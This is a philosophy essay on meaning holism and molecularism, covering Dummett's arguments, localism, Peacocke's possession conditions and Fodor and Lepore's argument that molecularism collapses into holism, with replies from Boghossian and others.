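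Her better reply is that understanding can show piece by piece even though it is not made up of pieces. The philosopher Donald Davidson's theory of interpretation provides a model. An interpreter of an unknown language observes which sentences a speaker accepts in which circumstances, and must work out both what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes. Gaifman compares this to solving a system of equations with two kinds of unknowns. We can consider x + y = 5 and x − y = 1 separately, but we need both to find that x is 3. Similarly, the interpreter observes one utterance at a time but uses them all to work out what any sentence means.

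Dummett objects that people often fail to understand a sentence because they don't know one of its words, and he thinks a holist cannot account for this. Gaifman shows how a holist could. We can test whether someone understands each word by using it in other sentences, much as engineers find a faulty part by trying it in other machines. Suppose John does not understand "Alice thought that her uncle was a bachelor". To test "uncle", we check whether he accepts that X is an uncle of Z when he accepts that X is a brother of Y and that Y is the mother of Z. To test "thought", we check whether he understands other sentences about what people think. If he passes these tests but sees no connection between "X is a bachelor" and "X is unmarried", then "bachelor" is the word he doesn't understand.

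Gaifman adds that the test is practical only if John already knows a good deal of English. So the test doesn't show that anyone could understand "bachelor" without other words. But it draws on a small part of the language, and John's ignorance of koalas wouldn't affect the result. Dummett can fairly ask why understanding "bachelor" should require knowing anything about koalas.

The holist may answer that the best theory of everything John says treats his language as a single system, and that no part of such a theory needs evidence of its own. Dummett concedes that a holistic theory would often agree closely with his own in local cases, much as Einstein's theory of gravity approximates Newton's, but he insists that the dispute is still one of principle. Gaifman asks what phenomena could decide between the two theories of meaning, as observation decided between Einstein and Newton.

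Dummett's manifestation argument requires that each item of a speaker's knowledge of her language show in some ability of its own. This is stronger than the reasonable requirement that her knowledge show in what she says and does. Anyone who accepts the stronger requirement has already accepted that knowledge of meaning comes in separate items, so the argument is unlikely to persuade a holist.

Even with that requirement, the argument would establish only a limit on what a speaker must know to understand a word. It would not establish an ordering, because a single limited ability, such as sorting things into red, green and blue, can involve several words that depend on each other. People also use words they only partly understand. In another of Gaifman's examples, Jill knows that Terry is a man and wants to know whether he is married. She can find out from "Terry is a bachelor" even if she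 does not know that only men are bachelors. The ability she manifests is limited, but that may be because she only partly understands the word.

### Deduction

In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler proved that nobody could walk through Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. People could already have shown this by checking all 5,040 orders of crossing them, but Euler found a shorter way. A walker who passes through a district needs one bridge to enter it and another to leave, so every district except those where she starts and finishes must have an even number of bridges, but all four districts of Königsberg had an odd number.

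Dummett uses the example to pose a puzzle about how deduction can be both valid and fruitful, meaning that it gives us new knowledge. If recognising that the premises are true already does everything needed to recognise that the conclusion is true, it is unclear how anyone learns anything. If it does not, it is unclear what entitles us to the conclusion. He thinks a molecularist can solve the puzzle and a holist cannot. Pinto's reconstruction of his case against the holist comes to this:

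1. A theory of meaning must explain how deduction can be both valid and fruitful.
2. To explain validity, it must show that our inferences agree with meanings that sentences have independently of those inferences.
3. If global holism is true, sentences have no such meanings, because every inference helps to fix them.
4. So a global holist cannot explain validity.

Dummett's own solution distinguishes direct from indirect ways of establishing a sentence. The direct way follows the structure of the sentence and gives it its meaning. To establish directly that 6 is even and perfect, one establishes that it is even and that it is perfect, then joins the results. To establish the conclusion about Königsberg directly, one checks the routes. Euler's proof is indirect. It is valid because it cannot conflict with the direct method, and it is fruitful because people who could have checked the routes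 may never have done so.

Wright uses Dummett's example of people who can count but not add to show what a holist has to give up. These people say that someone has miscounted only when they observe a mistake, such as counting a nut twice. After we teach them to add, if someone counts 17 hazelnuts and 29 walnuts but only 45 nuts altogether, they will say that she miscounted or that a nut has gone missing, even if nobody saw either happen. A molecularist can ask whether this new use of "miscounted" is faithful to what the word meant before, but the global holist that Dummett describes cannot, because she denies that any part of the old language has the same meaning as a part of the new one.

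The problem is most serious when someone draws a conclusion she did not already believe. On the strictest holism, the words in the conclusion no longer mean what they meant in the premises, so the inference is invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she could later repeat the argument with the new meanings, and it would then be valid. But that is not the inference by which she learned the conclusion. A holist who accepts that different sets of beliefs can produce the same meaning avoids this problem.

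Other holists can challenge premise 2. A holist can describe which arguments speakers accept, what they take one another to be committed to, and how they correct each other. This seems to describe adequately how people communicate, including by reasoning, though it provides no standard of meaning independent of the practice of inference by which to judge that practice. Dummett wants such a standard partly because he hopes to criticise established practices, including classical logic. But he needs a separate argument that a practice must meet the standard, since people can evidently understand each other without one. Gaifman adds that people do revise entrenched ways of thinking without such a standard, by suspending some connections between concepts, keeping others, and then connecting the pieces in a new way.

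It is also doubtful that a molecularist can always apply the standard. Wright imagines that the people who learn to add come to accept the rule that 17 + 29 = 45. We are confident that if they counted all the nuts carefully, they would get 46. But if a careful count seemed to give 45, we would keep our arithmetic and say that somebody had miscounted or that a nut had disappeared. We are judging their rule by ours, and it is hard to see how observation could independently show that ours is faithful to counting and theirs is not.

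Pinto raises a similar problem for ordinary statements. Outside mathematics, direct evidence is rarely conclusive, since new information may lead us to withdraw a judgement we were justified in making. Suppose we have direct but fallible grounds for denying that pigs fly, and someone infers by the rules for "tonk" that they do. The rules might be at fault, but we might instead have misapplied the direct method on that occasion. Dummett's test for bad rules is therefore less decisive here than in a formal system.

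Pinto also objects that Dummett's account makes the fruitfulness of deduction depend on our cognitive limits, so that a being without those limits would not find deduction useful. This consequence seems tolerable to me, because a being who saw at once everything that followed from her beliefs would learn nothing from a proof such as Euler's.

Dummett suggests that anyone who declines to justify logic in his way must become a holist. Wright's reply is probably the best defence of a middle position. Consider someone who has learned to use foot rulers and yardsticks without definitions. By measuring, she can tell that four feet are not a yard, but she can't rule out that three feet are 0.9981 yards. If we then stipulate that three feet are exactly a yard, we make the meanings of "foot" and "yard" more precise. Perhaps we do the same for "or" and "not" when we accept every sentence of the form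 "A or not A". Logic would then supply some of the grounds for asserting a sentence, so a speaker would need to know some logic to master all of those grounds, but she would not need to know the whole language. A few logical words would become prerequisites for many others, which is compatible with a limit on prerequisites.

The argument from deduction would establish an ordering if it were sound. Old sentences would have their meanings before anyone devised new ways of proving them, so those meanings would not depend on the vocabulary of the new proofs. Gaifman accepts this for some parts of mathematics, although he is sympathetic to holism. Fermat's last theorem is a claim about natural numbers that a high-school student can understand. Its eventual proof uses concepts that nobody had in Fermat's time and that only an expert can follow, but it did not change what the theorem means. Gaifman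 also holds that understanding the real numbers requires understanding the natural numbers, but not the reverse.

Outside mathematics, he accepts the order that Dummett illustrated with "fragile", in which sentences about what people hope or forget depend on simpler sentences but not the reverse. Neither ordering implies that the units are small. Gaifman thinks that people must understand the natural numbers as a whole system, and the part of language that does not mention hopes and beliefs is very large.

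A holist cannot derive these orderings just from a theory of which sentences imply which, so Gaifman would have her add them explicitly. He also thinks it very hard, if not impossible, to derive from such a theory a useful measure of how strongly one word depends on another. By contrast, when someone walks from one room to the next, she changes the gravitational field at every point of the globe, but physicists can ignore the change because they can calculate how small it is.

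## Localism and other ways of choosing the cluster

A molecularist who cannot measure how strongly one word depends on another can still look for a rule that picks out the inferences that fix a word's meaning. From "This is sugar", nearly everyone would infer "This is sweet". Many would also infer that it dissolves in water and is bad for the teeth. Some would infer that it came from sugar cane, which is often false because much of the world's sugar comes from beet. Dummett's ordering of words does not determine which of these inferences belong to the cluster that gives "sugar" its meaning, and other philosophers have proposed different ways to decide.

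### What people ascribe meanings for

In *Precis of Coming to Our Senses*, Devitt (1997) defends a form of molecularism he calls localism. He thinks philosophers should first ask why people ascribe meanings. People mostly do so in sentences such as "Ann believes that there is sugar in the jar", and Devitt thinks they have two purposes. They want to explain behaviour, such as Ann's reaching for the jar when her coffee is bitter, and to learn about the world, since Ann's belief is some evidence of what the jar contains. He counts a property of a word as a meaning if it is the kind of property people ascribe in this way and it is what makes the explanation succeed or the belief count as evidence. The constitutive inferences are the ones that make up such a property.

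Devitt treats the question of which properties these are as empirical. People ascribe beliefs about wheels both to engineers and to people who know nothing about mechanics, and beliefs about Cicero both to people who knew him and to people who have only seen his name in a philosophy book. These ascriptions generally serve their purposes, even though the believers draw very different inferences. The believers have no large set of inferences in common, so a meaning they share cannot consist of such a set. Devitt adds that people classify most things by a few properties because they want to generalise. An economist who defined money by all its relations to the rest of the economy would need a new definition at every moment and could not generalise about money.

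None of this requires a priori knowledge (knowledge that does not rest on experience). If being unmarried is part of the meaning of "bachelor", then "All bachelors are unmarried" reduces by definition to the logical truth that all unmarried people are unmarried. But Devitt thinks competence with a word is a skill, not a body of knowledge about the word, so a speaker need not know what constitutes her meanings. He also thinks logic is open to revision in light of experience. So he can agree with Quine that no belief is immune to revision and still be a molecularist.

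Devitt's argument from shared beliefs works against large clusters, but it also threatens small ones. A toddler, a chemist and a man born without a sense of taste can all believe that there is sugar in the jar, and it is hard to name even one inference about sugar that all three must draw. Devitt recognises the problem for names and natural kind words. Speakers are often too ignorant or too mistaken to describe what they refer to, so he explains the reference of at least some words by causal relations to things. On his view, "sugar" might have no constitutive inferences, while "bachelor" has one or two.

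The two purposes can also pick out different properties of the same word. Suppose Ann believes there is sugar in a jar but has never heard the word "sucrose", the chemist's name for table sugar. Someone who wants to predict how she will answer "Is there any sucrose?" should not credit her with the belief that there is sucrose in the jar, but someone who only wants to know what is in the jar may. Devitt concludes that a word has more than one meaning at once. One is its property of referring to a certain thing. Another is its property of referring to that thing in a certain way, and only this one could include inferences.

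### Inferences that a thinker must find compelling

In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke looks for the constitutive inferences in the thinker's own reasoning. He writes about concepts, which he takes to be what words express, and he identifies a concept by what someone must do to possess it. Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, sets out the general form:

Concept F is the unique concept C to possess which a thinker must meet condition A(C).

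Fodor points out in *Unpacking a dog*, in the London Review of Books, that one could fill in this form trivially by saying that to possess F is to possess F. Peacocke wants conditions that explain more than that. On his account, to possess the concept "and", a thinker must find three inferences primitively compelling because of their form: from p and q as separate premises to "p and q", from "p and q" to p, and from "p and q" to q. An inference is primitively compelling if she finds it compelling, has not derived it from anything else, and can possess the concept without treating it as answerable to anything else.

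The condition also settles what "and" contributes to the truth of a sentence, namely whatever makes the three inferences valid. Prior's "tonk" can make no such contribution, because its two rules cannot both be valid. If A is true and B is false, the first rule requires "A tonk B" to be true and the second requires it to be false.

"Sugar" does not fit this model well. Ann finds it compelling that sugar is sweet without deriving it from anything else, but it isn't primitively compelling, because she treats it as answerable to how sugar tastes. Peacocke's condition for "red" instead describes the perceptual circumstances in which a thinker would be disposed to judge that something is red. A similar condition for "sugar" might mention taste, but it would exclude the man who cannot taste anything and let in artificial sweeteners.

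Sometimes the condition for possessing one concept has to mention a second concept, whose own condition has to mention the first. Peacocke calls such a set of concepts a local holism and gives a single condition for the whole set. For two concepts, the form becomes: F and G are the unique concepts C and D to possess which a thinker must meet condition A(C, D). Block's physics terms are natural candidates. Suppose equal forces act on two carts and one accelerates less. The condition for "force" might include inferring that this cart has more mass, but that inference is equally part of the condition for "mass". Stating the two conditions together removes the circularity, provided A(C, D) describes what the thinker does without assuming she already has either concept.

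Ludwig thinks the most important question about Peacocke's approach is whether many concepts have conditions that meet this proviso. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2001) argues that the account is circular and that its distinction between constitutive inferences and those that depend on factual beliefs is dubious. A condition can also cover two concepts or thirty thousand, and one that covered thirty thousand would describe the global holist's view. A molecularist who adopts Peacocke's form therefore needs a separate reason to think that local holisms are small.

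### Competent speakers who reject the inference

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of molecularism generally accept that a constitutive inference would have to be valid, but object that speakers can coherently doubt the validity of the inferences molecularists propose. Tyler Burge (1986) imagines a man who knows what people say about sofas but comes to suspect that they are works of art or religious objects, not furniture for sitting on. He admits that people occasionally sit on them, but thinks most sofas would collapse under the weight. His theory is false, but it is about sofas. He can explain it to other people, and they can disagree with him and propose tests.

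A similar case involves the word "sugar". After years of buying and eating sugar, Ann reads a pamphlet and concludes that pure sugar has no taste and that the manufacturers secretly add a sweetener. She would no longer infer "This is sweet" from "This is pure sugar". Her friends would say she had acquired a silly belief about sugar, and it would be odd for them to say she no longer knew what the word meant.

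Timothy Williamson (2003) argues that the point holds even for logical words, using the example of Vann McGee, a logician who published an apparent counterexample to modus ponens, the rule that allows us to infer B from "If A, then B" and A. Before the 1980 American election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. It was reasonable to believe that if a Republican won, then if Reagan did not win, Anderson would. It was also reasonable to believe that a Republican would win. But it was not reasonable to believe that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would, because Carter was much more likely to. Most logicians think McGee is wrong about the rule, but nobody thinks he doesn't understand the word "if".

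A molecularist can reply that McGee is still disposed to use modus ponens in daily life, and that his theory only overrides the disposition. That may be true, but a determined logician might train himself out of the habit, and other speakers would probably still regard him as understanding "if". A molecularist can also reply that the community's inferences fix the meaning, and that an eccentric speaker shares it because she defers to other people. This helps with Ann, who still wants to use the word as her grocer does. But the molecularist must then say whether the majority's inferences count or the experts', and experts such as McGee also disagree.

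### Inferences that a system treats as analytic

Élisabeth Pacherie (1994), in *Holophobia*, thinks that Fodor overestimates how much Quine's attack on the analytic/synthetic distinction (the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact) matters for psychology. In her view, to defeat the more radical forms of holism, we need only distinguish what a cognitive system treats as if it were analytic from what it treats as if it were synthetic. Rives (2005), in *Concepts*, takes a similar approach and defends the analytic/synthetic distinction itself as part of psychological explanation.

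Suppose Ann's neighbour Bob, offered sugar made from beet, says "That's not real sugar" and refuses to change his mind. He apparently treats "Sugar comes from cane" as if it were analytic. Ann is surprised to learn about beet but changes her mind, so she treats the same sentence as if it were synthetic. Bob's inference can belong to his cluster even though it often leads to false conclusions, because the test concerns how he reasons, not what is true. Psychologists could in principle apply the test by observing which beliefs people give up when challenged.

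But people hold on to beliefs for many reasons. Hardly anyone would give up the belief that people eat sugar, whatever the evidence, yet this seems to be a very well-supported fact and not part of what "sugar" means. The test needs a way to tell this kind of stubbornness from Bob's. Also, if Bob's inference helps fix what he means, he and Ann mean different things by "sugar". Their clusters are small but do not match, so a smaller version of the holist's problem with communication returns.

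### Clusters that vary with context

Akeel Bilgrami proposes that the cluster changes from one conversation to the next. In *Reference and Naturalism* (1998), he argues that meaning has to reflect how a person thinks of a thing, not only which thing she is thinking of. The case of "table salt" and "sodium chloride" also supports this conclusion.

If a person's beliefs contribute to her meanings, however, no two people will have quite the same meanings overall. In his 1992 book *Belief and Meaning*, Bilgrami accepts this for what he calls aggregate content, which depends on everything a person believes. He holds that people communicate using local content, which depends only on the beliefs that matter in the context. When a host asks Ann whether she would like sugar in her coffee, the relevant beliefs are that sugar is sweet and has a certain colour and texture. Her beliefs about beet and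 dentists are irrelevant. She and her host probably share the relevant beliefs, so they mean the same thing by "sugar" on that occasion.

The proposal works best when the speakers agree. If Ann tells her host that sugar causes gout and he denies it, the disputed belief is relevant, and including it would give them different local contents. Bilgrami therefore excludes the topic of a dispute and counts only what the two parties agree on. But the disputed belief may explain why Ann refuses sugar and her host takes it, and local content was partly meant to explain such behaviour.

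Agreement also causes trouble. The Stanford encyclopedia gives the example of two people who both believe that all sugar comes from sugar cane, and who are considering which product comes from only one type of plant. Their shared belief is relevant to the question, so it helps fix what they mean by "sugar" in that context. Their answer, "sugar", then seems to be correct by virtue of what they mean, although it is wrong.

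### Weights in place of membership

Each of these proposals sorts inferences into those that belong to the cluster and those that don't, at least in a given context. One could instead let every belief count but give some more weight than others. Jackman (1999) develops a holist view of this kind in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, which allows different sets of beliefs to produce the same meaning.

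Jackman uses the principle of charity to derive meanings from beliefs. On this principle, a word refers to whatever would make the speaker's beliefs true as far as possible, with deeply entrenched beliefs counting for more. For example, someone who calls salamanders "lizards" does not mean "lizard or salamander" by the word, because that interpretation would make some of her more central beliefs false, such as her beliefs that all lizards are reptiles and that she uses the word as zoologists do.

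The table applies this idea to Ann's word "sugar" with invented weights. The powder in her jar is really an artificial sweetener. Each column gives one thing she might be referring to, and a belief adds its weight to the column if the belief would be true on that interpretation.

| Ann's belief | Weight | Cane and beet sugar | Cane sugar only | Sugar or sweetener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I use 'sugar' as other people do" | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
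| "Sugar is sweet" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| "All sugar comes from cane" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "The powder in my jar is sugar" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 15 | 7 | 6 |

Ann therefore refers to both cane and beet sugar, and her belief about cane is false. If she gives up that belief, the totals become 15, 5 and 6, and the reference stays the same. It also stays the same if she reads the pamphlet and decides that sugar is not sweet, which makes the totals 10, 2 and 1. So Burge's kind of case is not an objection here, since no single inference about sugar is compulsory. But if she stopped caring how other people use the word, the totals would be 5, 7 and 6, and she would mean cane sugar.

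Jackman's view is still holist, because he places no limit on which beliefs count. His *Descriptive Atomism and Foundational Holism* distinguishes what a word means from the facts that explain why it means that. The meaning of "sugar" might just be its reference, which involves no other word, even if the explanation of that reference involves all of Ann's beliefs. The weights also need not be local. The heaviest belief in the table is about other people's usage, and a similar belief would carry great weight for almost every word she knows. To get from entrenchment to clusters, one would need to show that the beliefs with the most weight for "sugar" involve a few particular words and have much less weight for words such as "squirrel".

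### An exact statement of graded local holism

Local holism without degrees is the view that some words form clusters in which each word's meaning requires the meanings of the others, and that these words depend on only a small part of the vocabulary in total, including any words outside the cluster. The view is false if no meanings depend on each other or if the dependence spreads through most of the language.

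For the graded version, we need a scale that runs from 0, for no change in a word's meaning, to 1, for a complete change. Graded local holism is then the claim that we can divide the vocabulary into clusters, each containing a small part of it and many containing several words, so that the following holds for most words in the clusters with several members:

1. Changing the meanings of the other words in the cluster would change the word's meaning a great deal.
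2. Changing the meaning of any one word outside the cluster would change it only slightly, if at all.
3. Changing the meanings of all the words outside the cluster together would still change it less than changing the rest of the cluster.

The third condition is necessary because small effects can add up. Suppose that "sugar" depends to degree 0.08 on each of five words in its cluster and to degree 0.00002 on each of 30,000 other words. Each word in the cluster matters 4,000 times as much as a word outside it. But if the effects simply add together, the cluster contributes 0.4 and the other words contribute 0.6, so "sugar" depends more on the words outside its cluster than on the words in it.

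The claim could also fail because every word matters about equally to every other, or because dependence declines so gradually from one word to the next that any division into clusters would be arbitrary. Dependence might also run strongly in only one direction, as when "crimson" depends on "red" but not the reverse. Dummett's ordering allows any number of such cases, whereas graded local holism allows only a few. The terms "small", "slightly" and "a great deal" need definite values before anyone looks at the evidence, or a defender could choose values afterwards to fit it.

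The scale must also measure changes in meaning, not just changes in what people infer. Cozzo, in *Does epistemological holism lead to meaning-holism?*, points out that archaeologists infer the age of the megaliths on Île Longue from levels of radioactivity only because they accept a good deal of physics and some botany. A discovery in botany could change their conclusions about the megaliths, but that would not show that the meaning of "megalith" had changed.

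Cozzo's main example seems to favour some kind of localism. To find out whether someone understands "strawberry", nobody checks whether she understands "hairdryer". He distinguishes strong holism, on which any change elsewhere in the language changes the meaning of "strawberry", from virtual holism, on which we can never rule out that such a change does so. Taken literally, graded local holism may be compatible even with strong holism. If "strawberry" depends on "hairdryer" to a degree of 0.00002, then changing "hairdryer" changes "strawberry", though far too little to notice.

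A defender of the graded view can adopt a many-to-one function like Jackman's, so that most small changes in what determines a meaning leave the meaning unchanged. Or she can give the answer that Block attributes to some holists, that meanings need only be similar. The second response requires a measure of similarity. Measuring how similar two people's meanings for "sugar" are by how many of their beliefs about sugar they share presupposes sameness of meaning, because they share the belief that sugar is sweet only if they mean the same thing by "sweet". Jackman instead counts beliefs as shared when they are true under the same conditions, and he thinks a holist can explain sameness of truth conditions by way of reference.

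### Graded, vague and shifting boundaries

Graded dependence is easy to confuse with vagueness and context-sensitivity. Height, for example, is graded, but each person has a fairly exact height. The word "tall" is vague because some people are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. It is also context-sensitive, since a man who is tall for a jockey may be short for a basketball player.

The same differences apply to the inferences from "sugar". If dependence is graded, the inference to "sweet" might contribute a lot to the word's meaning and the inference to "dissolves in water" a little, and both amounts could be precise. If the cluster has a vague boundary, "sweet" is clearly in it and "bad for the teeth" is clearly out, but there may be no fact about whether "dissolves in water" is in. On this view, the inferences need not have weights. If the boundary moves with context, as Bilgrami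 thinks, "dissolves in water" might be definitely in the cluster during a chemistry lesson and definitely out of it at breakfast.

The average can be the same for a graded boundary and a moving one. Suppose that "dissolves in water" contributes fully to the meaning of "sugar" in three conversations out of ten and not at all in the other seven. Its average contribution is 0.3, the same as if it contributed 0.3 in every conversation. We have to look at individual conversations to tell the two cases apart.

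## Fodor and Lepore's argument that molecularism collapses into holism

Every way of choosing a cluster assumes that some inferences matter to a word's meaning and others matter less or not at all. In *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), Fodor and Lepore argue that a molecularist isn't entitled to this assumption. If she admits that some inferences help to fix meaning, she must admit that they all do. Fodor and Lepore oppose holism, but if they are right, molecularism is unstable and the choice is between holism and atomism.

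We can set out the argument as follows:

1. Meaning is anatomic: nothing can have a meaning unless at least one other thing has a meaning too.
2. If some of an expression's inferences are constitutive of its meaning and others are not, there is a principled difference between them.
3. Only a distinction between analytic and synthetic inferences could supply that difference.
4. Quine showed that there is no such distinction.
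5. So either all of an expression's inferences are constitutive of its meaning, or none are.

Step 5 follows from premises 2 to 4. Premise 1 then seems to rule out "none" and leave "all", because the obvious reason why one meaning would require others is that inferences help to constitute it. Anyone who cannot accept "all" can take that as a reason to reject premise 1, as Fodor does.

Lepore (1996), in *Reflexions sobre l'holisme*, looks back at the argument with some doubts. He thinks it led many philosophers to holism without their noticing, but he and Fodor had trouble finding a holist who had stated it. In their book, they compared it to the paradox of the heap. If taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then a single grain is a heap, which is absurd. Lepore later decided that the comparison was wrong, because the argument against molecularism doesn't repeat a step.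 He restates it more simply: some Fs are G, there is no principled difference between the Fs that are G and those that are not, so all Fs are G.

This argument is valid if "no principled difference" means that the Fs do not differ at all in whether they are G. But then the second premise, applied to inferences, is already the claim that either all of them are constitutive or none are. If the phrase means only that nobody can say where the line falls, the premise is much easier to believe, but the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, nobody can say how many grains make a heap, but one grain still isn't a heap.

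### Two readings of "anatomic"

Lepore explains the terminology with examples from outside language. Being a rock is atomic, because a world could contain just one rock. Being a sibling is anatomic, because a world could not contain just one sibling, but two would be enough. Being a member of a crowd is holistic, because it takes many people to make a crowd.

Premise 1 has a weak and a strong reading when applied to meaning. On the weak reading, a word such as "cow" can have its meaning only if some other word has a meaning, no matter which. On the strong reading, "cow" requires a particular other meaning.

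The weak reading does not entail the strong one. Suppose nobody can mean cow by a word unless she contrasts cows with at least one other kind of animal. One speaker has words for cows and horses, a second for cows and goats, and a third for cows and pigs. All three meet the condition, and none could have had the word for cows alone, so the weak reading is true. But they have no other word in common, so the strong reading is false. Inferring the strong reading from the weak one is like inferring that somebody is everyone's mother because everyone has a mother.

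The argument works only on the strong reading. Lepore concedes this when he repairs his own version, which concerns what a person called Smith must believe in order to believe something else. The repaired premise is that for every proposition p there is another proposition q that Smith must believe in order to believe p. This premise guarantees that there are required beliefs for the molecularist to separate from the rest. If only the weak reading is true, there may be none. In that case "cow" requires no particular inference, but atomism is still false because the word cannot have meaning on its own.

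Most of the evidence for premise 1 supports only the weak reading. Lepore finds it hard to take seriously a mind whose only thought is that all French literary critics are holists, or a person who has the concept of DNA but no other concept from biology. But it is much less clear that there is any particular biological concept that everybody who thinks about DNA must have. Yen reports a different kind of evidence, from the philosopher Emma Borg. In "Jill is eager to please", Jill does the pleasing, while in "Jill is easy to please", somebody else does. Saying that "easy" stands for the property of being easy does not explain this contrast, so the word must carry some information about how it combines with other words. But "easy" behaves the same way with "catch" and "fool", so although it needs verbs of a certain kind, "please" need not be one of them.

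Holism also requires more than a large number of meanings. Fodor and Lepore define a holistic property as one that many things must have if anything has it. In *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, Ludwig (1993) replies that this is necessary for holism but not sufficient, because holism is about how meanings depend on each other, not how many there must be. In a hypothetical language, no word means anything until there are a thousand words, but people could start using "horse" for goats without affecting the meaning of "cow". This language satisfies Fodor and Lepore's definition, yet nobody would call it holistic. Ludwig therefore defines holism as requiring every meaning to depend on every other.

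### What Quine showed

A molecularist could say that the constitutive inferences are just the analytic ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* gives "Ophthalmologists are doctors" as an example of an analytic sentence, since anyone who knows what the words mean can apparently tell that it is true. "Ophthalmologists are ill-humored" is synthetic, since its truth also depends on what ophthalmologists are like. Similarly, the inference from "She is an ophthalmologist" to "She is a doctor" is analytic if the meanings of the words guarantee that it is valid.

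In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), Quine argued that nobody had explained the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. We might call "Ophthalmologists are doctors" analytic because replacing "ophthalmologists" with its synonym "eye doctors" gives a truth of logic, "Eye doctors are doctors". But then we have to explain what makes two expressions synonyms. Perhaps they are synonyms if exchanging them never turns a truth into a falsehood, even in sentences that begin with "Necessarily". This definition relies on necessity, which Quine thought we could explain only if we already understood analyticity.

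He also denied that we could escape this circle by defining analytic sentences as those that no experience could count against. A failed prediction counts against a whole group of sentences rather than a single one, and people can choose which of them to give up. They can keep almost any sentence if they change enough of the others, and they could have reason to drop any sentence. This is a claim about evidence, and turning it into a claim about meaning requires a further premise, such as that a sentence's meaning is its method of verification. Ludwig makes a similar point about theories of what people mean. We have to judge such a theory as a whole, but we also have to judge theories about comets that way, and nobody concludes that each comet is what it is only in relation to the others.

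Premise 4 is that Quine showed there is no analytic/synthetic distinction. Boghossian (1994), in *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, finds two versions of this claim in Fodor and Lepore's book. One is that there are no analytic inferences. The other is that we cannot explain which inferences are analytic by saying that people know them to be valid a priori.

The first version of the argument proves too much. If words have definite meanings, there are facts about whether two expressions mean the same. Suppose "vixen" and "female fox" do. Then replacing "vixen" with "female fox" turns the inference from "x is a vixen" to "x is a female fox" into a logically valid one, so the original inference is analytic. Anyone who thinks there are facts about meaning should therefore expect some analytic inferences. As Boghossian points out in *Does an Inferential Role Semantics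 Rest Upon a Mistake?* (1993), Fodor and Lepore say much the same in their book. They imagine a behaviourist theory on which a speaker uses "dog" and "shmog" in response to exactly the same stimuli. The theory implies that "Whatever is a dog is a shmog" is analytic for her, and they think it would be absurd to dismiss the theory, along with every other theory of meaning, just by citing Quine.

This doesn't give the molecularist everything she wants, because it guarantees only inferences between synonyms. "Gold" and "silver" may have no analytic inferences that distinguish them. If constitutive inferences had to be analytic, having too few analytic inferences would be nearly as bad for her as having none.

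The second version of the claim is more modest, but it leaves the argument incomplete. A molecularist can agree that the constitutive inferences are not the ones we know a priori and look for another way to pick them out, so Fodor and Lepore would have to show that there isn't one.

Lepore later admitted that the book was unclear about what Quine had shown. He settles on the interpretation that Quine showed we cannot explain analyticity in terms of notions such as inference and belief. If so, we cannot explain meaning in those terms either, and every theory that builds meaning out of inferences is false, including holist theories, on which all inferences count. This version of the argument would refute both molecularism and holism, so it would not show that molecularism collapses into holism. Lepore also concedes that he and Fodor find Quine's considerations impressive but not conclusive.

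In a later version of the argument, Fodor (1998) claims that nobody has managed to draw the distinction without begging the question, and that the best explanation is that there is no distinction to draw. The philosopher Wayne Wright (2002), in *Fodor's Epistemic Intuitions of Analyticity*, answers that a distinction may exist even if people fail to draw it. We can also point to clear cases without a general rule, such as the link from "bachelor" to "unmarried male" on one side and the link from "bachelor" to "lives alone" on the other. At most, he thinks, the past failures to draw the distinction put the burden of proof on those who believe in it.

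### Whether constitutive inferences must be analytic

Boghossian thinks the most interesting mistake is the assumption behind premise 3, that an inference that is constitutive of meaning must also be analytic. Suppose nobody can mean dog by "dog" unless she accepts the sentence "All dogs are animals." Then if someone means dog by the word, it follows that she regards the sentence as true, but not that it is true. He admits that he once accepted a tempting argument for the assumption, which wrongly concludes that the word's meaning guarantees the sentence's truth.

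For example, many eighteenth-century chemists held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Perhaps nobody could mean what they meant by "phlogiston" without being prepared to infer "This log is giving off phlogiston" from "This log is burning". The inference would then be constitutive of the word's meaning, but it would not be analytic, or even valid, because logs burn and there is no phlogiston.

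If Boghossian is right, the molecularist can draw her line even if Quine was right about analyticity. Quine thought that if someone seems to reject an obvious principle of logic, she has probably changed the meaning of a word such as "and", or we have translated her badly. He explained this by the principle's obviousness, not by its being true because of meaning. Obviousness alone would let in too much, since it is just as obvious that people eat sugar. But the molecularist could use another criterion. Pacherie, in *Holophobia*, relies on what a cognitive system treats as if it were analytic, and Devitt counts only the inferences that help determine what a word refers to.

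Fodor and Lepore replied to Boghossian's 1993 paper that by an analytic inference they meant one whose acceptance is constitutive of what a speaker means. That makes premise 3 true by definition. But premise 4 then amounts to the claim that no inferences are constitutive, which is the denial of molecularism. Boghossian objects that this begs the question and makes the rest of the argument unnecessary.

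In 1994, he wrote that nobody had given a satisfactory account of which inferences are constitutive, and that for all he knew there might not be one. Fodor and Lepore have therefore identified a serious gap in molecularism, but they haven't shown that nobody can fill it.

### Differences in kind and in degree

Yen agrees that Fodor and Lepore have not shown that a principled difference is impossible, but she argues that molecularists need one. Molecularists often rely on examples in which people stop making an inference, such as inferring "He is frustrated" from "He is a bachelor". The meaning of "bachelor" seems to stay the same, so apparently that inference never helped to determine it.

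Yen replies that a factor can help determine a result even if changing the factor sometimes leaves the result the same. Force, for example, is mass times acceleration, so 12 newtons will accelerate 2 kilograms at 6 metres per second squared, or 3 kilograms at 4. The force is the same in both cases, but it still depends on mass. Likewise, attendance may count towards a student's final grade even if missing one more class would still leave her with a B. Inferences also rarely change one at a time. People who stop thinking of bachelors as frustrated may also revise what they infer about marriage or loneliness, so the example doesn't isolate the link it is meant to test.

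She concludes that the molecularist needs an independent reason to put "unmarried" and "frustrated" in different categories. Otherwise, having given up atomism, the molecularist has no reason to stop short of holism.

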